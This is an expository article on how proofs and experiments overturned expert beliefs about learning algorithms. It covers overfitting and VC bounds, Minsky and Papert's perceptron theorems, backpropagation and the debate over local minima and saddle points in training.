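# When theory and experiment overturned expert beliefs about learning algorithms

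## What a learning algorithm is, and what counts as an overturned belief

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that derive rules from examples, whereas conventional software follows rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, image classifiers and chatbots are all made this way. Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a given procedure can learn, how many examples it needs and how reliable the result is. The field dates from the middle of the twentieth century, and its members have often held firm opinions about what would and would not work. Some of those opinions were shown to be wrong, with little room for argument, when somebody proved the opposite, solved a simple case exactly or ran the experiment. These reversals run from the perceptron, a simple classifier of the 1950s, to work of 2026. One small example can introduce most of the vocabulary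 needed to describe them.

### A curve through ten points

The best-known version is in Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006). Bishop takes ten values of x, evenly spaced between 0 and 1. For each one he computes sin(2πx), which traces one full wave, and adds a little random noise to get y. The ten pairs of x and y are the *training set*. The task is to predict y for a new x without knowing that the data came from a sine wave.

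A *model* is a formula with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. A straight line, y = w₀ + w₁x, has two parameters. A polynomial of order M, which adds terms in x², x³ and so on up to the M-th power, has M + 1. The *loss* measures how badly the formula misses. Here it is the sum, over the ten points, of the squared gap between the predicted y and the actual one. Training means finding parameter values that make the loss small.

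For a polynomial, a computer can solve for the best values directly. Nobody has such a solution for neural networks, which are long chains of simple linear and nonlinear operations with up to hundreds of billions of parameters, and there the usual method is *gradient descent*. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. The computer starts from some initial values, calculates the slopes, moves every parameter a little way downhill, and repeats:

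new w = old w − α × (gradient of the loss at old w)

The number α is the step size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of any such system: the architecture (the form of the formula), the data, the task (the loss), and the learning rule with its starting values. A statement that holds for one combination can fail when a single ingredient changes.

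The straight line fitted to the ten points misses the wave, while the cubic follows it well. The polynomial of order nine has ten parameters, enough to pass exactly through all ten points, so its loss is zero, but it swings wildly between them. In Bishop's run, the largest coefficient has a magnitude of 1.27 for the line and more than a million for the ninth-order polynomial. The polynomial's huge terms of opposite sign balance at the training points but not between them.

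Two measurements show the problem. *Training error* is the error on the examples used for fitting, and *test error* is the error on new examples from the same source. (When the answers are categories such as "cat" and "dog", error is the share of mistakes. For a curve, it is a measure of the gaps between the curve and the data points.) Boston University's *Generalization*, a 2026 course page, repeats the example with new test points. Training error falls with every increase in order and reaches zero at order nine, but test error is lowest for the cubic. A model *generalises* when its test error is low. It *overfits* when it fits chance details of its training examples and has higher test error as a result.

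Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) observe in *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* that people often use "overfitting" more loosely than that definition, both for a suspiciously close fit and for the poor predictions they expect to follow. Some of the largest reversals have concerned whether a close fit really leads to poor predictions, so the fit needs its own name. *Interpolation* means fitting every training example exactly, and it becomes possible at a definite model size. In the version in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), which has twelve training points, test error is lowest at order five and the curve first passes through every point at order eleven.

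Test error can also easily become misleading if the same test points are used to choose the model. The Boston course simulates an analyst who tries variants of a model on the same six test points and reports the lowest error. After about five tries, the true error of the chosen model stops improving, but the reported error keeps falling. By twenty tries, it is lower than any real model could achieve given the noise in the data.

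### Three questions

A learning algorithm raises three questions: whether the model can represent the answer, whether training will find it, and whether it will hold on new data. A yes to one leaves the other two open, and much confusion in the field's history came from mistaking one for another.

The straight line fails on representation, since no slope and intercept produce a wave. But a model that can represent the truth may still predict poorly. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) describes an experiment with data generated by a tenth-order polynomial. When the points were few and noisy, simpler polynomials could predict better than the tenth-order model, even though only the tenth-order model could represent the true function. Even with ten thousand points, predictions deteriorated quickly outside the range of x that the training data covered.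 Generalisation in the usual sense means predicting well on new examples that resemble the training data.

The polynomial's loss surface is a bowl, so gradient descent with a small enough step will reach the bottom, but it moves faster in some directions than in others. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) shows that along each natural axis of the bowl, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size and λ is the curvature along that axis. With α = 1 and curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the steepest axis is finished after one step. After a hundred steps, the middle axis has almost no distance left, while the flattest still has 37 per cent. In polynomial fitting, these slow directions are also the most sensitive to noise in the data. Stopping early leaves them largely untouched, which often lowers test error. The path training takes can therefore affect how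 well the result generalises, even when the end point is known. A neural network's loss surface is not a bowl, so gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to reach the bottom.

Theorists keep the three questions apart with a piece of accounting. The quantity to explain is the excess risk: the expected loss of the trained model on new data, minus the lowest expected loss that any rule at all could achieve. It splits into three parts, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) both set out, with small differences in bookkeeping:

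- *Approximation error* is the part due to the model class. It is the gap between the best rule in the class and the best rule of any kind.
- *Optimisation error* is the part due to training, the gap between the training loss actually reached and the lowest that the class allows.
- *Statistical error*, also known as generalisation error, is the part due to having only a finite sample, on which the measured loss differs from the expected one.

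Most of the straight line's error is approximation error, while most of the ninth-order curve's is statistical error. Researchers' interest has shifted among the three types of error over time. According to Simon and colleagues, the earliest theorists mainly asked what simple models could represent, and the emphasis shifted to generalisation once researchers began to see learning as a statistical problem.

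### What a theorem about learning covers

A theorem in this field applies to stated classes of models and problems, and it concerns either the worst case or the typical case. Readers tend to remember the conclusion and forget these conditions. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) recommends tracking which quantity each theory controls, under which assumptions, and which phenomena it doesn't cover.

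The no-free-lunch theorem rules out any single learning strategy that generalises on arbitrary data, so every positive result has to assume something about the source of the examples. The classical theory assumes only that new examples come from the same source as the training examples and, in its simplest version, that some rule in the model class labels them all correctly. It measures the *capacity* of the class, which is roughly how many different labellings of the data the class can fit. The standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, if each rule in the class labels points "yes" to the right of some cut and "no" to the left, a single point can receive either label, but no cut can label the left of two points "yes" and the right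 one "no", so the VC dimension is 1.

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) states the central result that, with n training examples, the lowest error rate any algorithm can guarantee for every permitted source is the VC dimension divided by n, up to a constant factor. If the dimension is 10 and n is 1,000, the ratio is a useful 1 per cent. If the dimension is a million and n is 50,000, the ratio is 20, or 2,000 per cent. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous* because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent, so the guarantee excludes nothing.

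A vacuous bound is true but gives no reason to expect success, which is easily mistaken for a reason to expect failure. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that some networks in practical use have so many parameters that, by the classical trade-off between approximation and complexity, they should be unable to learn, yet they do. Part of the explanation is that the VC dimension is the only problem-specific quantity in these bounds, as Martin and Mahoney point out in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017). The bounds don't depend on the learning algorithm or the rule to be learned, so they give the same number for gradient descent as for a procedure that always picks the worst curve through the data.

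The other part is the difference between the worst case and the typical case. Suppose a wrong rule disagrees with the right one on 10 per cent of examples. The chance that 100 random examples all fail to expose it is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000, and each further example lowers that chance by a tenth. With a fixed source of data, expected error can therefore fall exponentially. But a worst-case bound has to hold for every source at each sample size n separately, so an adversary can choose a different source for each n. If the adversary picks one in which the wrong rule errs on 1/n of examples, which is 1 per cent for 100 examples and 0.1 per cent for 1,000, the rule goes undetected with a probability of about 37 per cent at any n. The worst-case error then falls only as 1/n. Bousquet and colleagues object that real data do not behave this way, because the source in a given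 application stays the same as the sample grows.

Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, had tested the bound by training networks on simple functions and measuring their average error. In some cases the error fell exponentially, far faster than the bound. In others it fell as 1/n, with a constant close to the theoretical one. The bound alone could not be used to predict which would happen.

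Typical-case theory takes an average, whereas the classical theory takes a maximum. *Learning curves for Soft Margin Classifiers* (2002), for example, uses methods from statistical physics to give the expected behaviour over all possible training sets. Such predictions can be much sharper than a bound, but they depend on an assumed distribution of the examples and carry no guarantee for other kinds of data.

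### When a belief counts as overturned

A *reversal* here means that experts put a belief on record in a paper, a textbook or a public forecast, and a result that others can check later contradicted it. We require a prior record because people misremember what they expected once they know the answer. This definition excludes results that were merely surprising and opinions that slowly went out of fashion. A collection of reversals cannot show how often experts are right. A reversal may also leave a theorem intact and contradict only a forecast that someone drew from it.

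Proof is the most final kind of refutation, and it works best against beliefs containing "always" or "never", where one counterexample is enough. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, a 2003 survey, mentions that some classes with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension, which refutes the natural idea that a model with few parameters must have low capacity. The usual example is the rule "yes wherever sin(ωx) is positive", whose one parameter is the frequency ω. For any number of points placed at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and any way of labelling them, some frequency produces exactly those labels.

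An exactly solved model is a setting simple enough for a researcher to calculate the whole course of learning. A popular example is the deep linear network, a neural network stripped of every nonlinear operation, so that its output is just the input multiplied by several matrices in a row. Simon and colleagues recount that a 2014 analysis by Andrew Saxe and others solved the training of these networks under special starting conditions, and showed that such a network learns the components of a task one after another, the strongest first. An exact solution that exhibits a phenomenon refutes the belief that it cannot occur, or that it requires something exotic, and usually reveals the cause as well. Experiments are still needed to find out whether realistic networks behave the same way. The approach is also taught in a University of Toronto course, where the recommended first question about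 any odd behaviour of a neural network is whether linear regression shows it too.

In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents the exact polynomial fit as the standard illustration of overfitting, which is sound for plain least squares on noisy points. Many readers draw the broader conclusion that a model with so many parameters is bound to predict badly. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, kept the high order and changed the loss, adding a penalty on the coefficients that grows with the power of x. The model can still use high powers, but training relies on them only where they are needed to fit the data. Across 100 fits on each of three problems, the penalised polynomial of order 15 did as well as or better than both an unpenalised one of the same order and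 a quadratic, at every size of training set. The two order-15 polynomials had the same number of parameters, so that number cannot have been the whole cause of the poor predictions. An experiment like this is strong evidence against a claim that something must happen, but much weaker evidence for a new general law, because it covers only the settings that somebody tried.

Experiments settled several of the reversals before theory explained them, an order that is common in technology. Simon and colleagues cite the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. Boosting, a method of combining many weak classifiers into a strong one, kept improving on new data when experts expected it to start overfitting. Networks with far more parameters than examples generalised well, and small networks trained long after they had memorised their examples suddenly began to generalise, which is known as grokking.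 Researchers measured all three effects before they could explain them, and parts of the explanations are still disputed.

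## 1957 to 1988: What perceptrons can and cannot compute

In 1957 the US Office of Naval Research began funding a project at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, where the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing a machine that would learn to classify pictures. He called it the perceptron. Two mathematicians later proved that it could not do some of the things people hoped for, but they then misjudged what networks with more layers would do.

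### What Rosenblatt and the newspapers claimed

The Mark I, which Rosenblatt's team built in the late 1950s, had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Fixed wires connected the sensors to the association units, mostly at random, with up to 40 wires per association unit. An association unit fired when its incoming signals reached a threshold. Each response unit multiplied the signals from the association units by adjustable weights, added the results and fired if the total reached its own threshold. Small motors turned the dials that held the weights. These details come from Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which draws on interviews with many of the people involved.

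In the laboratory's bulletin, *Research Trends*, Rosenblatt (1958) announced a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control", but his calculations in the same article were more modest. After training on 100 squares and 100 circles, a perceptron with two groups of 100 association units should respond correctly to a shape it had already seen with probability 0.92, and to a new one with probability 0.85. With unlimited training, both probabilities should converge to 0.887. Rosenblatt also admitted that this version ended up giving the same response to everything when nobody told it the right answers.

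In a more technical paper in *Psychological Review* the same year, Rosenblatt (1958) showed that a perceptron succeeds only if pictures of the same class activate many of the same association units and pictures of different classes share few. When the classes were arbitrary collections of random dots, performance on new pictures could never be better than chance. He also reported a remedy for the machine's trouble with unlabelled pictures. If the stored values decayed over time, a simulated perceptron separated two dissimilar classes without being told which was which.

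The newspapers left out such conditions. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" on 13 July 1958 (Smithsonian magazine, *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*). An earlier *Times* report, which Olazaran quotes, said the Navy expected a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The demonstration behind these stories was a simulation on an IBM computer that classified 100 squares as being on the left or the right of the field and got 97 correct. Olazaran points out that the perceptron classified pictures by how much they overlapped on its grid of sensors, not by their shape. It would have failed to tell squares from triangles of similar size at random positions. Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and Rosenblatt (1962) insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost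 a brain model".

### If suitable weights exist, the rule finds them

A theorem about Rosenblatt's learning rule made the large claims plausible. The rule changes weights only when a response is wrong. If a response unit should have fired and did not, the rule adds a fixed amount to the weight of every active association unit. If the response unit fired when it should not have, the rule subtracts that amount. The *perceptron convergence theorem*, which Rosenblatt published in 1960 and 1962, states that if some set of weights classifies all the training pictures correctly, and every picture keeps reappearing, the rule reaches such a set after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights.

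The standard proof is short. Treat the threshold as one more weight, and reverse the signs of every picture that should not trigger the unit, so that correct weights give every picture a positive total. Write the weights as a vector w, start from zero and let each correction add the misclassified picture x to w. Suppose that some solution w\* of length 1 gives every picture a total of at least γ, and that no picture vector is longer than R. Each correction then increases the component of w along w\* by at least γ. It increases the squared length of w by at most R², because the total for x was not positive when the mistake occurred. After k corrections,

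kγ ≤ length of w ≤ R√k, and therefore k ≤ R²/γ².

Marvin Minsky of MIT, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, at first did not believe the claim. According to an interview that Olazaran quotes, Minsky came to accept that it was mathematically correct and began to worry about what such a machine could not do. The theorem guarantees that training will find the answer if the machine can represent it, but does not establish which answers the machine can represent. Minsky and Papert (1967) remarked in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that the large literature on perceptrons seemed to contain nothing on that question.

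### How much of the picture a unit has to see

Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert, also a mathematician, began with a grid of n points, each black (1) or white (0). A *predicate* is a yes-or-no property of the black figure X, such as "X is convex". The perceptron combines many partial predicates φ, each of which depends on only some of the points, and answers yes if

Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ,

where the α's are weights and θ is a threshold. The *order* of a predicate is the smallest k for which this is possible when no φ depends on more than k points. The definition allows any weights and any number of partial predicates, so a high order is an obstacle that no learning rule can remove.

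Minsky and Papert showed that it is enough to consider *masks*, partial predicates that are 1 when every point in some set is black. A mask can be written as a product such as x₁x₂x₃. Every predicate is a weighted sum of masks, so each has an order of at most n, and a perceptron whose units can depend on the whole grid can represent any predicate.

The simplest predicate with an order above 1 is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two points is black. With order 1, the weighted sum would be αx₁ + βx₂, and the four possible pictures would require

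- both white: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first black: α > θ
- only the second black: β > θ
- both black: α + β ≤ θ

The two middle lines give α + β > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so α + β > θ, which contradicts the last line. If masks can cover two points, a perceptron can compute exclusive-or, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when exactly one point is black and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or therefore has order 2. The popular statement that perceptrons cannot compute it is true only of perceptrons whose weights act directly on single points.

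### Averaging, and the proof for parity

Writing out the inequalities becomes impractical with many points, so Minsky and Papert used symmetry. Exclusive-or stays the same when the two points trade places. If the weights α and β work, then β and α also work, and averaging the two sets of inequalities shows that both points can have the weight γ = (α + β)/2. The weighted sum then depends only on the number of black points, s. To compute exclusive-or, γs − θ would have to be at most zero for s = 0, positive for s = 1 and at most zero again for s = 2. This is impossible because γs − θ is linear in s and cannot rise and then fall.

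The *group invariance theorem* extends this to any number of points. Suppose a group of rearrangements of the points leaves the predicate unchanged and only shuffles the partial predicates among themselves. If any weights work, then some working weights are equal for all equivalent partial predicates, meaning those that a rearrangement in the group can turn into one another. To prove this, we can apply each rearrangement to any working set of weights. Each result also works, because the predicate has the same value for a figure and its rearrangement. Adding the inequalities for all the rearrangements gives summed weights that still work for every figure, because a sum of positive numbers is positive and a sum of non-positive numbers is non-positive. Each summed weight is taken over the whole group, so it is the same for equivalent partial predicates.

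One consequence is that a perceptron of order 1 that ignores where a figure lies can only compare the figure's area with a fixed number, because all points are equivalent and carry the same weight. Minsky and Papert joined the opposite edges of the grid so that a figure could move across it without falling off. Gordon later obtained the same result for grids with edges in *Extension of the Group Invariance Theorem for Perceptrons*, using groupoids, in which some combinations of moves are undefined.

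The method gives its strongest result for parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd. Rearranging the points doesn't change the answer, so all masks of the same size can have the same weight. If s points are black, the number of satisfied masks of size j is the number of ways to choose j points from s, which is a polynomial of degree j in s. If no mask has more than K points, the whole weighted sum is a polynomial in s of degree at most K. This sum must be positive when s is odd and not when s is even, so it changes n times as s goes from 0 to n, the total number of points. A polynomial of degree K can change at most K times in this way, so K must equal n, and at least one unit must be connected to every point. The Mark I had 400 sensors and at most 40 wires to each association unit, so it could not have computed the parity of its full grid with any weights.

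Even a machine with such a unit would have difficulty learning to tell odd numbers from even ones. Minsky and Papert required a safe gap between the two answers, with a total above 2 for odd numbers and below 0 for even ones. The average weight of the masks of size j must then exceed 2ʲ in magnitude, which is about a trillion for 40 points. A learning rule that changes weights in fixed steps needs a comparable number of corrections. The convergence theorem still guarantees that this number is finite, but it can be far too large to be practical.

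### Figures, and what surprised Minsky and Papert

Convexity turned out to be easy for perceptrons. A solid figure is convex if the midpoint between any two of its points also belongs to it. A partial predicate can check two points and their midpoint, and fire if only the midpoint is missing. The figure is convex if none of these predicates fires, so convexity has order at most 3.

A figure is connected if a path runs between any two of its points without leaving it. Minsky and Papert proved that no perceptron of fixed finite order can recognize connectedness on grids of every size. They drew 2m + 1 horizontal rows, each 4m² squares long, and filled in the odd rows. The figure is connected exactly when each of the m even rows contains at least one black square to bridge the gap. For a perceptron of order K, averaging over rearrangements within the even rows turns its sum into a polynomial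 Q(x₁, …, x_m) of degree at most K, where x_i is the number of black squares in the i-th even row. Q must be positive when every x_i is positive, and must not be positive when any x_i is zero. If x_i = (t − (2i − 1))², then as t runs from 0 to 2m, one count is zero at every odd t and all are positive at every even t. Q therefore changes sign 2m times, but its degree in t is at most 2K, so K is at least m. Larger grids allow a larger m, so the required order grows without limit.

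Combining two properties of low order can also produce one whose order has no limit. If the grid is divided into three equal regions, A, B and C, then "A has more black points than C" has order 1, and so does "B has more black points than C". But the order of "both are true" grows without limit as the regions grow. To see why, let a be the number of black points in A minus the number in C, and let b be the number in B minus the number in C. If a perceptron of bounded order could compute the combined property for regions of every size, averaging would give a polynomial that is positive exactly when a and b are both positive. For a fixed positive b, the polynomial changes sign as a passes zero, so its highest power of a is odd. For a fixed negative b, it is never positive, so its highest power of a is even. But the highest power of a is the same for all except a few values of b, which is a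 contradiction.

| Property | Order | Minsky and Papert's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly M black points | 2 | |
| Solid convex figure | at most 3 | "interesting to discover" |
| Outline of a square | 3 | intuition suggests at least 4 |
| Odd number of black points | n | the worst possible case |
| Connected figure | no finite order | in line with what they suspected |
| Two order-1 properties joined by "and" | can be any order | the answer "may be surprising" |

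Minsky and Papert had expected connectedness to be hard for perceptrons, although Olazaran quotes their later recollection that the proof took many months. They were more surprised by a result about "and", by the low orders of several properties, and by how little memory an ordinary step-by-step program needs to test connectedness. Such a program can scan the grid and trace the edge of each new piece while remembering only two positions. For a grid of a million squares, that takes little more than 40 squares of tape on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer.

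Minsky and Papert had both worked on perceptrons for years before this project, and first met at a conference where their papers on the subject overlapped. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that they should have been exceptionally well placed to guess what such machines could do. Yet testing a guess sometimes took "years of struggle", and some of the guesses turned out to be seriously flawed. Papert's account is unusually direct testimony about the value of expert intuition, because it describes mistakes he and Minsky found in their own ideas about a machine simple enough to analyse completely.

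### The judgement that more layers would be sterile

The theorems cover machines with a single layer of adjustable weights, applied to units that each take input from a limited number of points. Minsky and Papert knew that these restrictions mattered. Near the end of the 1967 paper, they discussed machines built by A. Gamba, in which threshold units of order 1 feed into another threshold unit. The inner units can take input from the whole grid.

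Such a machine can compute parity easily. One inner unit fires if more than zero points are black, the next if more than one is black, and so on. The final unit adds their outputs with alternating weights, starting with +1, −1. With three black points, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. The machine needs about as many inner units as there are points, and no enormous weights. It also solves the problem with "and", because a separate inner unit can handle each half of the statement and the final unit can fire only if both of them do.

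Minsky and Papert were nevertheless "quite certain" that the deeper geometric properties remained out of reach. They conjectured that a two-layer machine for connectedness would need a number of inner units approaching the number of closed curves one can draw on the grid. They explained that they could not prove this because order has no meaning when an inner unit can take input from the whole grid, and because they had found no way to apply the averaging argument to the inner weights. A reader in 1967 could therefore already have found a clue to the next reversal in print, since the theorems did not cover machines with a second layer, and such machines solved two of the main examples.

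Minsky and Papert published their book *Perceptrons* in 1969. In a passage that Olazaran reproduces, they wrote that they saw no reason to think the virtues of the simple perceptron would carry over to versions with many layers. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem. They openly presented the claim as intuition, but it came after some 200 pages of proofs, and many readers gave it the same authority as the proofs.

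Rosenblatt's group had been working on deeper machines for years. A report edited by Rosenblatt (1963) includes Harry Kesten's note on convergence in "four-layer" perceptrons, which have two layers of association units. Nobody had a good rule for training the earlier layers, a problem Rosenblatt had listed among fifteen open ones in 1962. In a 1970 reply to Minsky and Papert's book, his colleague David Block wrote that they had taken the simple perceptron, a "temporary handhold", for the finished structure. Block also observed that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so failure at parity was no defect in a model of human perception.

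### Did the book end the funding?

Much of the field took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert thought this reading was almost inevitable in a research culture that looked for one universal mechanism of intelligence. He protested that more than half of the book was about what perceptrons can do, but conceded that it was partly motivated by hostility, since he and Minsky believed that money was going to misguided applications.

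Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that the book had "put a stop to those". The dates Olazaran collected fit poorly with this claim. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow had turned to signal processing by the mid-1960s. The network group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its funding in 1966 and moved to robotics. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. A colleague at Cornell blamed Rosenblatt's funding trouble on the Mansfield amendment, a rule in the 1970 defence budget that required research to have direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

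Berkeley (1997), in *A Revisionist History of Connectionism*, adds that rival approaches had achieved more. The program STUDENT, for example, solved algebra problems stated in simple English. Berkeley also disputes that Minsky was an enemy of networks, noting that he built a learning network in 1951 and published a theorem about networks in 1972.

The decline began too early for the book to be its sole cause, but the book's arguments could have been, since Minsky had been making many of them at conferences since the late 1950s. Olazaran regards the book as the final push in a crisis that was already well advanced. Much of the evidence is recollections from twenty years later, so nobody can say how much of the decline was due to the criticism and how much to disappointing machines.

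### A rule for the hidden layer

A network that computes exclusive-or needs only one extra unit. In Olazaran's example, both inputs connect to the output with a weight of +1, and the output fires if its total exceeds 0.5. Both inputs also connect with a weight of +1 to a *hidden unit*, one that is neither an input nor an output, which fires only if its total exceeds 1.5. The hidden unit connects to the output with a weight of −2. If only one input is on, the output receives 1 and fires. If both are on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off. The hidden unit computes the product x₁x₂, so the output's total is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

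Choosing such weights by hand was easy, but Rosenblatt's rule could not find them, because a wrong answer at the output does not show what a hidden unit should have done. The slope of the error does not help either when units have hard thresholds, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged.

*Backpropagation* solves both problems. It replaces the threshold with a smooth S-shaped function, s, and calculates how the error depends on each weight, working backwards from the output. Let y be the output, t the correct answer and ½(y − t)² the loss. The output unit has an error signal δ = (y − t)s′, where s′ is the slope of the S-curve at that unit's current total. The slope of the loss for a weight v that leads from a hidden unit to the output is δ times the hidden unit's signal. For a weight that leads from an input x into that hidden unit, it is

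δ × v × s′ × x,

with s′ now taken at the hidden unit. Additional layers add further factors of the same kind. Gradient descent can then adjust all the weights together. Paul Werbos had described the method for networks in 1974, but it became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used it to train hidden layers. It appeared the same year in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work by Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group.

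One experiment in those volumes trained a small network on exclusive-or, which it learned after 2,232 training repetitions, each with one of the four possible inputs. Papert asked whether to be more impressed that the network had learned or that it had learned so slowly. He argued that all the published demonstrations were tiny and that no theory showed the method would still work on problems of realistic size. He and Minsky expected that it would not, and Papert complained that the new researchers had missed their warning that networks "scale very badly".

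Papert's reason was that combining tasks can make them harder to learn. He regarded exclusive-or as two easy tasks, recognizing "only the first" and recognizing "only the second", that are harder to learn together in one network. The 1969 book had proved that in some situations there is no limit to how many times harder the combination can be than its parts. Papert thought that researchers should assume new networks had the same problem until somebody had ruled it out. This was a sensible reason for caution in 1988, when the evidence consisted of toy problems, but a weak basis for a forecast, because in the 1967 example with "and" a second layer had removed the added difficulty entirely.

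Networks have since grown from a handful of weights to hundreds of billions, and developers still train them with gradients from backpropagation. Performance has generally improved as the networks, data and computing power increased together, so the method has not scaled very badly. The success of much deeper networks does not refute the conjecture about connectedness, which concerned machines with exactly two layers. Backpropagation came without a general counterpart to Rosenblatt's convergence theorem, and many researchers feared that training would get stuck in local minima, settings from which every small step makes the loss worse.

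## 1986 to 2026: Where gradient descent goes on an irregular loss surface

Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current parameters, so it cannot leave a local minimum even if much better settings exist. Critics of backpropagation expected it to fail for this reason, but they were wrong. Two later beliefs about gradient descent also proved false: that a popular variant called Adam had a valid convergence proof, and that training works only while the curvature of the loss stays below a limit set by the step size.

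### Grounds for expecting bad minima

In the epilogue to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert objected that backpropagation was only an efficient way to calculate a gradient. They thought many of its enthusiasts had mistaken it for a way around the known limits of hill-climbing. In the same year Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest presented a theorem that seemed to confirm the worry and made training networks with thousands of units look hopeless. They considered a network of just two hidden threshold units and one output unit, and asked whether any weights would make it classify a given training set perfectly. They proved that this question is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any in a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

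That inference has two gaps. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it covers training sets built to encode a difficult puzzle. It also fixes the size of the network, and Blum and Rivest gave an example in which training became easy with a more powerful network. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had already reported something similar in their 1986 article in *Nature*. Their networks very rarely got stuck in poor local minima, and did so only when they had barely enough connections for the task. They suggested that a few extra connections added dimensions to the space of weights, which provided paths around the barriers.

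That remark turned out to be close to the truth, but it was based on small networks, and the fear persisted for decades. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, still presented local minima as the usual explanation for difficulties in training. Hardness theorems also kept appearing. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and a similar result from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This removed the support for the lower bounds on training time in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) and for some of those in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020), but it did not affect Blum and Rivest's theorem.

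### Saddle points that look like minima

Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik gave the first exact counterexample in 1989. They proved that, for linear networks with one hidden layer and squared error, every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. All other points with zero slope are *saddle points*, where some directions lead downhill.

The smallest such network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the correct output equals the input, which we can set to 1, the loss is

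L = ½(ab − 1)².

The loss ½(ab − 1)² has slope (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b. Both slopes are zero when ab = 1, where the loss is zero, and when a = b = 0, where the loss is ½. From a = b = 0, increasing both weights equally lowers the loss, but increasing one and decreasing the other raises it, so this point is a saddle, not a minimum.

A saddle can still delay training for a long time. Suppose training starts at a = b = 0.01 with a step size of 0.1. Each weight grows by only about 10% per step, and after twenty steps the loss has fallen from 0.500 to 0.495, so someone watching it might well conclude that training was stuck. By step sixty the loss is about 0.002.

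Dauphin and colleagues argued that this is what usually happens in large networks. Drawing on statistical physics, random matrix theory and experiments, they concluded that saddle points are a deeper difficulty than local minima in problems with many dimensions, and that the high plateaus around saddle points give the false impression of a local minimum. At a point with zero slope, the loss may curve up or down in each direction. As a crude illustration, if a coin toss decided each of 100 directions, all of them would curve upwards, making the point a local minimum, about once in 10³⁰ cases. Curvatures in a real network are not independent coin tosses, so their argument was about what is typical and was not a proof about any particular network.

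Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) extended the exact result to linear networks of any depth. But depth makes the saddles worse. With three weights in a row, the loss is ½(abc − 1)², which has no downward curvature at the origin. Near the origin, the loss falls only through the product abc, which is tiny when all three weights are small. The paper also covered nonlinear networks, but under independence assumptions that real networks don't satisfy.

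### Very wide networks, and small ones

In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent will almost certainly drive a nonlinear network's training loss to zero if the network is wide enough and starts from random weights.

To see why, let e be the list of errors on the n training examples. A small step of size α changes it to approximately

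new e = e − αKe,

where K is an n-by-n table. Its entry for two examples measures how much a step that corrects one of them also changes the prediction for the other. As long as K stays well away from any table that would leave some pattern of errors untouched, each step shrinks the total error by at least a fixed percentage. In a very wide network, each weight has to move so little that K hardly changes, and the favourable starting conditions last until the error is gone. The loss surface may have bad minima elsewhere, but training never goes near them.

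These early proofs required networks far wider than any in use. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the requirement to a number of parameters proportional to the number of examples, and showed that it can't be reduced further by more than a logarithmic factor. Reaching a global minimum does not by itself guarantee that such large networks predict well on new data.

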